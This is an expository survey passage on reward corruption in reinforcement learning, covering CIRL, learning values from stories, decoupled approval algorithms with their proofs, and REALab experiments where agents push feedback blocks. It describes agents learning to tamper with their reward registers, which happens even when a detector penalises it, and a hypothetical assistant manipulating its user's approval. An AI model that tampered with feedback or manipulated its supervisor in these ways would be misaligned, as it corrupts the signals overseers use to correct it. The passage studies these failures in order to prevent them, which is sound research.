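An agent may instead infer its goal from what a person does. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, an agent and a human act in the same environment, and only the human knows the reward function. If the human chooses one action over another, the states that follow the first should be worth at least as much as those that follow the second. This gives the agent information about states other than its own, but mainly about those it could reach in a few steps. Suppose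 the human's action on a square grid gives information about the present tile and its direct neighbours. The agent can then assess a corner tile from only three tiles, itself and its two neighbours, so the vote is certain to work only if there is at most one corrupt tile, however large the grid is.

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison suggested in 2016 that agents could learn human values from stories such as novels, news reports and fairy tales, which describe events and how people judge them. Stories can cover more states than other sources because an agent can hear one almost anywhere about almost any state. If every tile on a 25-tile grid offered reward readings for all the others, a vote would tolerate 12 corrupt tiles.

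The remaining type of reward information is occasional careful evaluation by a person, a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The supervisor can evaluate any state while the agent is back in the laboratory. If the laboratory is safe, the agent needs only one evaluation per state and does not have to take a vote among several.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluation can overcome sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions, while ordinary reward and CIRL probably cannot do so completely. They expect agents that combine several sources of reward information to be safest, because each source adds arrows to the graph. People also learn their values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgements.

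Later experimental work gives some support for combining sources, although its agents could not seek out corruption. In *MAVRL* (2026), when the gridworld's actions became less reliable, policies trained on rewards inferred from several feedback types lost performance more gradually than those trained on a single type. When the experimenters corrupted the feedback and kept its total amount fixed, combining types made up for most of the faulty types, but not all.

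### A misread human action

Everitt and colleagues give an example in which corruption misleads a CIRL agent. They were responding to researchers who had disagreed informally about whether such agents are vulnerable to corruption. Some had argued that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt what it observes, because it treats its observations only as evidence.

There are two rooms. The agent can go to either room at any time, or it can wait. If it waits in room 2, the human can push towards room 1 or room 2, but a push may fail, and the agent does not know how reliable each push is. In room 1, the human's action has no effect. Whenever the agent waits in room 2, it sees the human push towards room 2, but half the time they end up in room 1 anyway.

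The agent considers two explanations. The probabilities below follow from the transition diagram that Everitt and colleagues give in the conference version.

| | The human prefers room 1 | The human prefers room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room 2 corrupt? | Yes | No |
| Human's true action in room 2 | Push towards room 1 | Push towards room 2 |
| Action the agent sees | Push towards room 2 | Push towards room 2 |
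| Chance that this action leads to room 1 | 50% | 50% |

Both explanations predict the same observations, so the agent cannot tell them apart by waiting longer. If it thinks there is probably no corruption, it concludes that the human prefers room 2 and stays there permanently. If the human actually prefers room 1, the agent's regret is as high as possible.

The agent went wrong, without trying to deceive itself, because all its evidence about either room comes from room 2. The observation graph has no arrow leaving room 1 because the human's action makes no difference there and so reveals no preference. If the human could also influence events in room 1, and the agent knew that room to be safe, the theorem's first condition would hold. Everitt and colleagues add that misleading a CIRL agent takes a much more elaborate construction than misleading an ordinary agent, so CIRL agents may still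 be less vulnerable. They drew this graph by informal reasoning and left open how to derive one for CIRL in general.

### Where the conditions fail

Counting corrupt states makes sense for a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is and not on which state it is asking about, but much less sense for a mistaken person. If the robot asks the same supervisor about the shower from 25 different rooms, and the supervisor wrongly believes that showering is good for robots, it gets 25 matching false answers. The theorem counts all 25 rooms as corrupt, and the agreement between the answers is no evidence that they are true. A biased selection of stories has the same effect. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors probably need different assumptions.

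The theorem also requires the agent to know which state it is in. Suppose the shower corrupts the robot's location signal as well as its reward, so that the signal indicates the kitchen, the bedroom or the hall on different visits. The robot would then count one corrupt room as three separate sources of reward information. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and corrupt state signals as open questions.

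A related problem arises when the person giving feedback cannot see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example with three outcomes, a, b and c, in which a and c look identical to the human. If the human considers a and c equally likely on seeing this view, comparisons with b reveal only the average reward of a and c. Rewards of 0 for a and 1 for c fit the feedback as well as 3 for a and −2 for c, so a learner may choose a even if it is the worst of the three. More comparisons of the same views would not help, wherever the agent was when it received them.

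The most serious gap for a study of tampering is that the corruption is fixed, as it was on the 2017 grid. Including the sensor's condition in the state would let the corruption vary, but it can create other problems. A grid of 25 tiles becomes 50 states, half of them with a broken sensor. If a broken sensor falsifies every reading, q is 25, and a vote would need more than 50 states when only 50 exist. A safe laboratory is also no longer safe if the robot arrives there with a broken sensor. If the damage is permanent, the grid also violates the theorem's requirement that the agent can reach every state from every other.

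The same problem affects human feedback. In Kumar and colleagues' corrupt feedback MDP, the user is part of the state that the agent acts on, so an agent that changes the user's opinion in one room also changes the answers it will get in every other room.

These results are all proofs about ideal agents, and the 2017 experiment did not test them. The policy in the proof also needs a finite list of states that it can visit one by one, whereas a learner in a large world has to generalise from the few states it has seen. Uesato and colleagues later decoupled feedback from the agent's action instead of its state, and trained agents with this feedback.

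## Decoupled approval and its tests in small tabular worlds

The agents in the previous section asked about states other than their own, and their guarantees failed once an agent could spread corruption from one state to another. Uesato and colleagues applied a similar idea to actions. Their agent takes one action and asks its supervisor about a separately chosen one.

### Asking a question and getting a corrupt answer

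The corrupt feedback MDP (CFMDP) is the setting for this method. It is a tuple

⟨S, A, D, K, p₀, T, R, γ, c⟩

in which S, A, T and γ have their usual meanings, R(s, a) is the true reward function, and p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. K is the set of queries the agent can send, D is the set of possible answers, and the corruption function c now acts on these answers.

At time t the agent is in state S_t, takes action A_t and sends a query K_t. The supervisor's true answer is δ(S_t, K_t). By the time it arrives, the environment has moved on to S_{t+1}, and the agent observes

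c(S_{t+1}, K_t, δ(S_t, K_t))

The corruption depends on the state the agent has just reached, so an action can corrupt the answer that arrives straight after it.

The tuple leaves out the feedback function δ because δ is not part of the task. Kumar and colleagues separate the environment designer, who sets the task and the possible corruption, from the agent designer, who decides what feedback the agent will learn from. An agent designer who sets δ = R and always makes the query equal the action gets ordinary reinforcement learning with corruptible rewards. Other choices of δ could supply demonstrations or advice.

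### Approval and the assumption about corruption

Uesato and colleagues use approval feedback. Each query is an action, and δ(s, k) is a number that is higher the more the supervisor approves of action k in state s. The supervisor has already taken long-term consequences into account, so the agent can be myopic, with γ = 0. This requires a supervisor who knows the environment well enough to judge actions correctly, which the proofs assume.

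Like the earlier proofs about corrupt rewards, they also need a limit on the corruption. Uesato and colleagues assume additive, query-independent corruption:

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

Each state s adds a fixed offset c_s to the true answer d, regardless of the query. One example is a button that adds 10 points to the supervisor's score. The agent chooses whether to press it, but once pressed, it adds 10 to the score for any action the agent might have asked about.

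Unlike the majority vote in the previous section, this assumption sets no limit on how many states are corrupt. It also allows for lasting damage, because the state can record that the button is stuck.

Ordinary approval learning still fails under the assumption. The agent always asks about the action it is taking, so it prefers the action a with the highest

δ(s, a) + expected offset after taking a

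Even a small influence over the corruption can make an agent prefer a bad action if the corruption is large. Suppose a bad action scores 1 less than the best action but is 5 percentage points more likely to lead to the only corrupt state. The agent will prefer the bad action if the offset in that state is more than 1/0.05 = 20.

### Two actions chosen separately

One remedy is for the agent to propose each action and wait for a score before carrying it out. Any tampering would come too late to affect that action's score, but the agent could not act until the supervisor answered.

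Decoupled approval avoids the wait. At every step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, which may be the same by chance. It takes one, asks for feedback on the other, and learns only from that feedback. The approach is a version of approval direction, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared early drafts online, they also noted its similarity to counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems that learn only from answers their supervisor has not seen.

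The smallest test case, Example D9 in the paper, has two actions and two states. The good action has a true approval of 1 and leads to a clean state. The corrupting action has a true approval of 0 and leads to a state with an offset of 10. Approval does not depend on the current state.

An ordinary approval agent observes approval of 1 when it takes the good action and 0 + 10 = 10 when it takes the corrupting one, so it learns to take the corrupting action.

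Now let p be the probability that a decoupled agent takes the corrupting action. The offset arrives with probability p whichever action the agent asks about, so the average answers are

1 + 10p for a query about the good action, and

10p for a query about the corrupting action.

The good action's average answer is higher by 1 for every value of p. Even an agent that tampers on 99 per cent of its steps would see an average answer of 10.9 for the good action and 9.9 for the other. This does not yet show that a learning algorithm will use the advantage correctly.

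### The policy-gradient version

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating values first. The policy π_θ has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(k | s) is the direction to move θ to make action k more likely. The algorithm moves θ in that direction, taking a larger step when the score is higher.

Decoupled approval policy gradients, or DA-PG, use the update

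θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π_θ(k | s)

where k is the query, d̃ the observed approval and α the learning rate. Replacing k with the action taken would give the ordinary version.

Under the assumption above, d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′, where s′ is the state reached. The expected update therefore has two parts, apart from the factor α:

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c_s′ ∇ log π_θ(k | s)]

The first part is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval. In the second, the offset depends on the action taken and the gradient depends on the query. Since the agent draws these independently, the expectation splits into a product:

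E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)]

The second factor is always zero. To see this, write it as a sum over queries and use ∇ log π = ∇π / π:

Σ π_θ(k | s) ∇ log π_θ(k | s) = Σ ∇π_θ(k | s) = ∇ Σ π_θ(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change and the corruption term disappears, however large the offset is. Irpan (2017) uses the same fact to explain the common technique of subtracting a baseline from the score, which reduces noise in ordinary policy-gradient learning without changing the average update.

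Individual updates can still be badly wrong. Suppose one parameter controls the policy in Example D9 and the agent currently chooses each action half the time. The gradient is +0.5 for a query about the good action and −0.5 for one about the corrupting action. The four combinations of action taken and action queried are equally likely.

| Action taken | Query | Observed approval | Push towards the good action |
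|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | +0.5 |
| Good | Corrupting | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupting | Good | 11 | +5.5 |
| Corrupting | Corrupting | 10 | −5 |

The average push is +0.25, the same as without corruption. An ordinary approval agent would encounter only the first and last rows, and its average push would be −2.25.

The update in the last row pushes the decoupled agent strongly towards tampering, and only the update in the third row compensates for it. The standard deviation of a single update is about 3.7, so the agent needs roughly 220 updates before the average push is as large as its typical random error. Decoupling removes the bias but does not remove this variance. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* describes high variance as the usual weakness of the basic algorithm even without corruption, and here a large offset increases it.

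Uesato and colleagues distinguish what an algorithm tends to do at each update from where it ends up. They call the update incentives aligned if the expected update never lowers expected approval in any state. They prove this for DA-PG when the policy is an adjustable mixture of two fixed policies, since the expected update then always shifts weight to the one with higher approval. Convergence to the best policy is harder to guarantee, but it follows if expected return is a concave function of the parameters, because there are then no lower peaks where learning could get stuck. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition.

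### The Q-learning version

Decoupled approval Q-learning, or DA-QL, keeps a table of approval estimates. With γ = 0, the update has no term for future values:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and usually asks about that action too, but each choice has its own random exploration. The agent therefore queries some actions much more often than others. To compensate, DA-QL divides the learning rate by the probability of the query:

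α = α₀ / (M(s) π_K(k | s))

Here α₀ is a constant, M(s) counts the visits to state s, and π_K(k | s) is the probability of asking about k. This is called an importance-sampling correction. If the agent asks about the good action 95 per cent of the time and the corrupting action 5 per cent of the time, an answer about the corrupting action gets a learning rate 19 times as high as an answer about the good action.

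Let C be the expected offset at this step. The expected change in Q(s, k) is the probability of the query times the expected change if the agent makes it:

π_K(k | s) · α · (δ(s, k) + C − Q(s, k)) = (α₀ / M(s)) (δ(s, k) + C − Q(s, k))

The query probability has cancelled, so all the estimates in a state move at the same expected rate. C is also the same for every query. For any two queries k and k′, subtracting one expected change from the other leaves

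(α₀ / M(s)) [(δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′)) − (Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′))]

The corruption cancels out, so on average the difference between the two estimates moves towards the difference in true approval. Uesato and colleagues prove that it converges to that value with probability 1. The estimates themselves may remain too high, but the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly.

The proof requires the probability of each query to stay above α₀, because dividing by a smaller probability could produce learning rates above 1. DA-QL therefore keeps querying actions that currently look bad, even as it gradually stops taking them at random. The agent must also keep returning to a state for its estimates there to converge.

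### How tampering returns without the correction

Without the correction, DA-QL can learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues removed the division by π_K(k | s) and ran the algorithm on Example D9. The estimates were higher for the corrupting action on almost every step, although the expected answer at each step was still higher by 1 for the good action.

This happens because the policy changes during training. Suppose training has two equally long phases. In the first, the agent takes the corrupting action 10 per cent of the time and asks about it equally often. In the second, it does each 90 per cent of the time.

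| | Average answer about the good action | Average answer about the corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 2 | 1 |
| Second phase | 10 | 9 |
| All answers, counted equally | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Both phases, counted equally | 6 | 5 |

The good action leads in each phase, but the corrupting action leads by a wide margin when all the answers are combined. This happens because most queries about the corrupting action come from the phase in which the agent is also tampering, where answers tend to be inflated, while most queries about the good action come from the clean phase. The importance-sampling correction gives both phases equal weight, as in the last row, and restores the good action's lead of 1.

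The query does not influence the corruption, but the policy influences both the query and the action taken, which statisticians call confounding. The query and the action are independent for any one policy but correlated over training as a whole.

In practice the agent cycled between the corrupting action and the good one. While it preferred the corrupting action, nearly every answer was inflated by 10, so its occasional queries about the good action slowly raised the estimate for that action. When this estimate became the higher of the two, the agent switched to the good action and the corruption stopped. Its frequent queries about the good action then returned answers near 1, and the estimate dropped sharply. The agent now seldom asked about the corrupting action, so the estimate for that action hardly changed and was soon the higher one again.

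DA-PG needs no separate correction. Its gradient ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, so the update already divides by the probability of the query.

This result complicates the causal arguments for current-reward-function agents. The uncorrected learner came to prefer corrupting queries, even though a diagram of a single step in Example D9 has no path from the query to the corruption, which suggests that the agent has no reason to prefer them. The two versions of DA-QL receive the same feedback and differ only in their learning rates, so the objective alone does not determine whether a learner tampers. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse the whole training process instead of assuming that the agent maximises a given function.

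*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) reports a similar failure in a game with no tampering. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward is 1 higher if it cooperated on the previous step and ½ lower if it cooperates now. An agent that maximizes only its present reward should always defect, since this gives it ½ more whatever it did before. But in three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 and one random action in ten kept cooperating on about 80 to 90 per cent of steps. The reward for having cooperated on the previous step acts like the offset in Example D9. It tends to arrive while the agent has a cooperative policy, so the learner credits it to cooperating now.

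Five runs are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show that it does not depend on the details of DA-QL. The experimenters reduced it by moving several learners around copies of the game, so that each one faced the results of another's last action.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that learners based on action values may fail to reach the best policy in environments where rewards depend on the agent's policy. The answers in Example D9 depend on the policy through p, but the corrected learner still finds the best policy there.

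### A hundred runs of each algorithm

Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on Example D9. They drew the Q-learning agents' initial estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and initialised the policy-gradient agents from the same distribution. They counted a run as favouring the good action if that action had the higher estimate on more than 80 per cent of steps.

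| Algorithm | Runs favouring the good action |
|---|---|
| DA-QL with the correction | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Q-learning with ordinary approval | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Policy gradients with ordinary approval | 0% |

The comparison is fair to the ordinary learners because they had the same supervisor and opportunities to tamper. In every run of the corrected DA-QL, the good action ranked first on more than half the steps.

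Uesato and colleagues attribute the DA-PG failures to very unfavourable starting points, from which the agent never explored enough to learn. The failure rate is plausible, because with these initial values the corrupting action starts at least 7 points ahead in about one run in twenty. If the policy uses softmax with temperature 1, it initially chooses the good action less than once in 1,000 steps in those runs. The expected update still favours the good action, but it is tiny.

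The 15 per cent for uncorrected DA-QL also depends on where the agent starts. In a separate test, Uesato and colleagues set the initial estimates to 0 for the good action and −1 for the corrupting one. The uncorrected version then frequently learned the good policy, while ordinary approval learning quickly learned to tamper. An ordinary agent gets an inflated score for the corrupting action every time it takes it, but a decoupled agent gets one only when it takes the action and asks about it on the same step. If taking it and asking about it each have a 5 per cent chance, the decoupled agent gets the inflated score once in 400 steps and the ordinary agent once in 20. Decoupling can therefore protect an agent that rarely tampers at first, even when the learning algorithm is flawed.

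### A thousand random worlds

Uesato and colleagues designed Example D9, a single world, to expose the problem. To test DA-PG more widely, they randomly generated 1,000 worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They drew the true reward for each state and action from a log-normal distribution, which produces mostly moderate values and a few large ones. They drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to 1.

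Each state's offset came from another Dirichlet draw, multiplied by a large number, so the corruption was larger than the rewards and differed from state to state. The supervisor was a Q-learning agent trained in the same world without corruption, and it approved of actions according to what it had learned.

In each world they trained one agent with DA-PG and one with ordinary approval policy gradients. An agent succeeded if its true return exceeded 80 per cent of the supervisor's. The DA-PG agent succeeded in all 1,000 worlds and the ordinary agent in 35 per cent of them. On average, the ordinary agent received more observed approval and less true approval, as expected of an agent that seeks out corrupt states.

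DA-PG's 1,000 successes in a row would be unlikely if it failed in more than about 0.3 per cent of worlds of this kind. They are strong evidence that its expected advantage persists despite the noise of actual training, at least when the agent can keep a separate entry for every state.

The ordinary agent may have succeeded without resisting corruption. It can do well by luck if the best actions also lead to highly corrupt states, or if all four actions lead to them about equally often. The true rewards are also always positive, so even a poor policy earns some reward towards the 80 per cent.

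The experiment did not test the assumption about corruption, because every world was built to satisfy it. The supervisor was also unusually good, having learned from the true reward, which the other agents never saw. A human supervisor would have to judge many actions that the agent does not take, and so predict their consequences without seeing them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may make decoupled approval harder to give than ordinary approval.

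### Actions that raise their own approval

One reader of the early drafts worried about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback. The two algorithms contain no such model, since neither needs to know which states are corrupt or by how much. But the proofs depend on an assumption about how feedback can go wrong, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings.

Some departures from it do little harm. Suppose the corrupting action in Example D9 replaced every answer with 10 instead of adding 10. The average answers would be (1 − p) + 10p for the good action and 10p for the corrupting one, so the good action's average would still be higher by 1 − p. The agent would learn more slowly the more it tampered, but it would not learn to prefer the corrupting action.

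The serious problem is corruption that depends on the query. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the observed feedback specifically for queries about itself. For example, a personal assistant that promotes addictive games might persuade its user that a good assistant promotes them. When the assistant later asks about promoting games, its earlier promotion inflates the user's approval, though the user's approval of other actions need not change.

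In Example D9, suppose that the corrupting action adds 10 only to answers about the corrupting action. The average answers become

1 for the good action, and

10p for the corrupting action.

The good action now leads only if p is below 0.1. An agent that starts below this threshold will tend to tamper less over time, and one that starts above it will tend to tamper more. If the tampering action added 100 points, the threshold would fall to 0.01. Ordinary approval has no such threshold, because the comparison is 1 against 10 whatever the value of p.

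Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee may hold if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose self-aggrandising actions at every step, but they do not prove it. A low probability may not be enough if the effect lasts. Suppose the assistant promotes games on one step in 1,000, and each attempt changes the user's opinion for the next 1,000 steps. The user's opinion is then distorted about 63 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 10, the average answer about promoting games is 6.3, compared with 1 for the good action.

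Uesato and colleagues next tested decoupled approval in a 3D environment that cannot reproduce this case. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent there cannot use the objects that carry feedback to permanently raise the score for particular actions only.

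## Decoupled approval with neural networks in a 3D world

In the tabular worlds, the agent kept a separate estimate for every state, and the corruption exactly satisfied the assumption behind the proofs. An agent that sees a room through a camera rarely gets the same image twice, so it needs a neural network that can apply what it learned from one image to others. The main proofs do not cover this kind of learning. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained decoupled agents in simulated 3D rooms where they could physically disturb their own feedback. To the researchers' knowledge, no one had run experiments on tampering incentives in agents with neural-network policies before.

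### Feedback stored in movable blocks

The rooms are part of REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues built on an internal simulator. Most simulators send the reward directly to the agent, but REALab first encodes it in the positions of objects. A register consists of two blocks, the base and the offset, and the distance between them represents a number. At each step the feedback function, a program that stands in for the supervisor, writes its feedback to the register. The agent then reads the number from the blocks. If it has pushed or thrown one of them, it reads a different number from the one the program wrote.

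Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts all later ones. For example, to send a 3, the program puts the offset block 3 units from where the base block should be. If the agent pushes the offset block 20 units further away, it reads 23, but the program repositions that block at the next step. If the agent instead moves the base block 20 units in the opposite direction, every later reading is 20 too high.

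The proofs assume that corruption adds a constant to every answer, regardless of the query. A displaced base block comes close to this, but Uesato and colleagues count REALab among the settings where the assumption does not strictly hold, so the theorems do not guarantee that decoupled approval will work there. One likely reason for the mismatch is that a decoupled agent also sends its query through a register. If the agent knocks against that register, it may get a score for an action it did not ask about, an error that adding a constant cannot reproduce.

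### The Unlock Door task

In the main task, the agent has a fixed amount of time to collect apples. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each, and another room, behind a locked door, contains a large apple worth 10. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first, then go to the sensor and fetch the large one.

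Standing on the sensor earns no reward, so a myopic agent that learned from rewards would have no reason to go there. An approval agent can therefore solve the task only if its supervisor's scores account for what the sensor makes possible.

To measure tampering, Uesato and colleagues compare the feedback function's output with the number the agent reads from the register. Apart from small irregularities in the simulated physics, the two are equal unless the agent has disturbed the blocks. They count an episode as tampering if the two numbers ever differ by more than 10. A single collision can therefore count as much as a whole episode spent moving blocks. Smaller errors do not count, although an error of 5 could easily exceed the difference in approval between two ordinary movements.

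Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the positions of the registers because otherwise the agents never discovered tampering. This makes the test more informative because an ordinary learner now has a realistic chance of failing it. But the tampering rates are weak evidence of how often agents would tamper in a room that wasn't arranged to help them discover it.

### Where the approval came from

No human scored any actions. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent that received the true reward directly instead of through registers. This Non-embedded agent is the experiment's oracle. Its network estimates Q(s, k), the return from taking action k in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The approval signal for the other agents is

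δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − the average of Q(s, k′) over all actions k′

If an agent had three possible actions with estimated returns of 12, 11.5 and 11, their approval scores would be 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A positive score means the action is better than the average action in that state.

The approver had learned to solve the task before the decoupled agents began training, and it could score any action instantly. The decoupled agents never saw the true reward, but the approver had learned from it. The experiment can therefore test whether an agent learns well from good approval that arrives through a corruptible channel. It does not show how designers could obtain such approval without a secure source of true reward.

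The approver was also tampering-agnostic, meaning its training included no penalty for disturbing the blocks. Uesato and colleagues chose this because supervisors will often be unable to recognise tampering. This choice also makes the results easier to interpret, since a low tampering rate cannot be due to the supervisor explicitly discouraging tampering.

Even this approver was not ideal, because it scores actions as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. With little time left, it may approve of collecting another small apple because a skilled agent could still reach the large one, even though a clumsier learner should already be heading for the sensor. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect how the learner currently behaves. The supervisor would then have to keep changing its scores during training, which people might find unnatural.

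### Agents and training

The Q-learning agents use R2D2, an algorithm that trains a network with memory on experience from many copies of the agent running in parallel. The policy-gradient agents use PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Uesato and colleagues turned each into a decoupled approval agent by drawing its query separately from its action and setting the discount factor to 0. The ordinary learner, Standard RL, is an R2D2 agent that maximises the discounted rewards it reads from its register.

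Most agents trained for 8 hours with 80 parallel copies, about 100 million steps in total. Standard RL trained for 24 hours, so it had more time to discover tampering. Uesato and colleagues aimed to compare the agents' final behaviour, and the results give little information about how quickly each one learns. After training, they froze each network and averaged its results over 5,000 episodes. The reported figures are averages over two training runs with different random seeds.

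### Results on Unlock Door

| Agent | Feedback during training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | Reward through a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering penalty | Reward through a register | 84% | 1.2 |
| Non-embedded (oracle) | True reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| DA-QL | Approval through a register | 12% | 11.9 |
| DA-QL without the correction | Approval through a register | 19% | 10.2 |
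| DA-PG | Approval through a register | 6% | 13.7 |
| Offline imitation | Demonstrated actions directly | 8% | 14.0 |
| DAgger (imitation) | Demonstrated actions directly | 8% | 14.0 |

Standard RL learned to tamper and almost stopped doing the task. Its average return was 1.0, so it can have collected the large apple in at most one episode in ten. Uesato and colleagues report that its observed returns were roughly 300 times as large as those in the non-embedded setup, which would put them in the thousands. Like the agent on the corrupt tile in the 2017 grid, it collected a very high observed reward and hardly any true reward.

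The Standard RL agent still tampered in 84 per cent of episodes when it was penalised each time a trained detector recognised tampering.

DA-PG tampered no more often than the oracle and earned 93 per cent of the oracle's return, while DA-QL earned 80 per cent. Ordinary approval agents, which had the same approver but asked about the action they were taking, tampered in 26 per cent of episodes with Q-learning and 18 per cent with policy gradients. Both decoupled agents improved on the ordinary approval agents that used the same learning algorithm, but those agents already showed most of the difference from Standard RL.

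### Why the baseline is 6 per cent

The Non-embedded agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, because its reward does not depend on them. It still disturbs them in 6 per cent of episodes. The blocks are solid objects in the room where it is hurrying to collect apples, and it has no reason to avoid them.

Kumar and colleagues therefore compare each agent's tampering with that of a baseline agent, the oracle. Standard RL's tampering rate was 72 percentage points higher than the oracle's, DA-QL's was 6 points higher, and DA-PG's was no higher. There is little reason to expect an approval agent to tamper less than the oracle, because its approver is the oracle's network and is just as indifferent to the blocks. Uesato and colleagues say that decoupled agents should not pursue corruption, but cannot be expected to actively avoid it with such an approver.

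### The gap between the two decoupled agents

DA-QL's rate of 12 per cent is twice the baseline. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction needed by the Q-learning version may work less well with a neural network. Each update to a table changes only one entry, whereas updating a network for one action also shifts its estimates for other actions and similar images. This may upset the balance the correction is meant to create.

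Another possible cause is that R2D2 stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, so one batch can contain answers from periods when the agent often tampered and from periods when it rarely did. This mixture misled the uncorrected learner in the tabular example. PPO should be less affected because it trains on recent experience from nearly the same policy. Uesato and colleagues did not test this explanation.

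The gap may also have little to do with decoupling. Among the ordinary approval agents, which need no correction, Q-learning still tampered in 8 percentage points more episodes than policy gradients. The Q-learning agents also earned lower returns, so perhaps they were less skilled at moving around the room and bumped into the blocks more often.

Removing the correction raised DA-QL's tampering rate from 12 to 19 per cent and lowered its return from 11.9 to 10.2. This agrees with the tabular result, although the effect is much smaller here.

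### Imitation through the same blocks

An agent can also learn from a demonstrator who shows it the right action. In offline imitation, the demonstrator chooses every action during training, and the agent learns to predict these choices. Such an agent may do badly once its own mistakes take it into situations the demonstrator never encountered. DAgger reduces this problem by letting the agent choose 90 per cent of the actions during training while it still learns what the demonstrator would have done.

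DAgger and offline imitation both did well in the table, with a return of 14.0 and a tampering rate of 8 per cent. But their feedback did not pass through registers, so these results cannot be fairly compared with those for decoupled approval. When Uesato and colleagues sent the demonstrator's actions through registers, DAgger's return fell to roughly half its earlier value and offline imitation's to about a quarter.

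Uesato and colleagues attribute most of this to the way the registers store information. The demonstrator's answer is an integer that stands for an action. If 2 means "turn left" and 3 means "go forward", an agent that has accidentally moved the base block by one unit reads "go forward" every time the demonstrator recommends turning left. They found that random movements often caused a constant error like this for the rest of an episode. The same error in approval scores shifts every score equally, so the differences between actions stay the same.

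The blocks therefore suit approval better than imitation. The experiments did not test a different encoding, which might make imitation more robust, or corruption that distorts the differences between scores, which would be harder for approval agents.

### The Seek-Avoid task

In the second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent must collect objects that give positive reward and avoid those that give negative reward. Uesato and colleagues changed the approver for this task by adding a penalty for tampering during its training, calculated from the true and observed rewards.

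| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 68% | 1.6 |
| Non-embedded | 1% | 14.1 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |

The decoupled agents again did the task well and rarely tampered. Ordinary approval agents also tampered in only 1 per cent of episodes, so the experiment provides no evidence that decoupling reduced tampering. Uesato and colleagues attribute the low rates to the new approver. The decoupled agents still had a higher return than the ordinary approval agents.

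The most important result from this task, which is not in the table, is that an approver with no tampering penalty tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from it. The approver probably disturbed the blocks while collecting objects, because nothing had taught it to leave them alone. Decoupling stops corrupted scores from biasing what the agent learns, but it does not help with this problem, because an agent that correctly learns its supervisor's preferences will also learn the supervisor's careless habits.

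The remedy for Seek-Avoid required more information from the designers than the one for Unlock Door, because they needed both the true and the observed reward to calculate the penalty. Outside a simulation, designers with reliable access to the true reward could usually train an agent on it directly.

### How much the seeds can show

With 5,000 evaluation episodes, chance would change a measured rate of 6 per cent by only about a third of a percentage point, so training is the larger source of uncertainty. Uesato and colleagues report that the tampering rate varied by less than 3 per cent between seeds for all agents except Standard RL, and that almost every agent's return varied by less than 1. The gap between DA-QL and DA-PG is larger than this variation, as is the effect of the correction on Unlock Door.

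Standard RL's tampering rate varied by 20 per cent across three seeds. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to unstable training caused by its very large observed returns. The rate was still far higher than those of the decoupled agents.

An experiment with only two seeds can easily miss an occasional failure. Two of MCVL's ten Ant runs failed, and two runs picked at random from the ten would include neither failure 62 per cent of the time. Two runs would also usually miss DA-PG's occasional failures on the small tabular example.

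### The cost of approval

The approval network answered a query at every step, so each agent received about 100 million scores. A person giving one score per second without stopping would need more than three years to provide as many.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need far more feedback than human supervisors could give, but they point to approval methods that need less. Earlier researchers had used less than 15 minutes of human feedback to train agents to play the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels. Those agents also learned from unscored experience by training to reconstruct images. However, this earlier work did not use decoupling, and decoupling may make approval harder to give.

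A supervisor might find it easier to score larger decisions, such as a robot's choice of destination, than each command to a motor. Uesato and colleagues also suggest letting AI systems, such as the trained agent itself, help the supervisor with the evaluation.

Later experiments examined how good the approval has to be, although their agents did not use decoupled feedback. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained short-sighted agents with approval that accounted for long-term consequences. They report that better foresight in the approval improved the agents' policies, but even noisy foresight could work well. The approver may therefore not need to be as accurate as the one in REALab.

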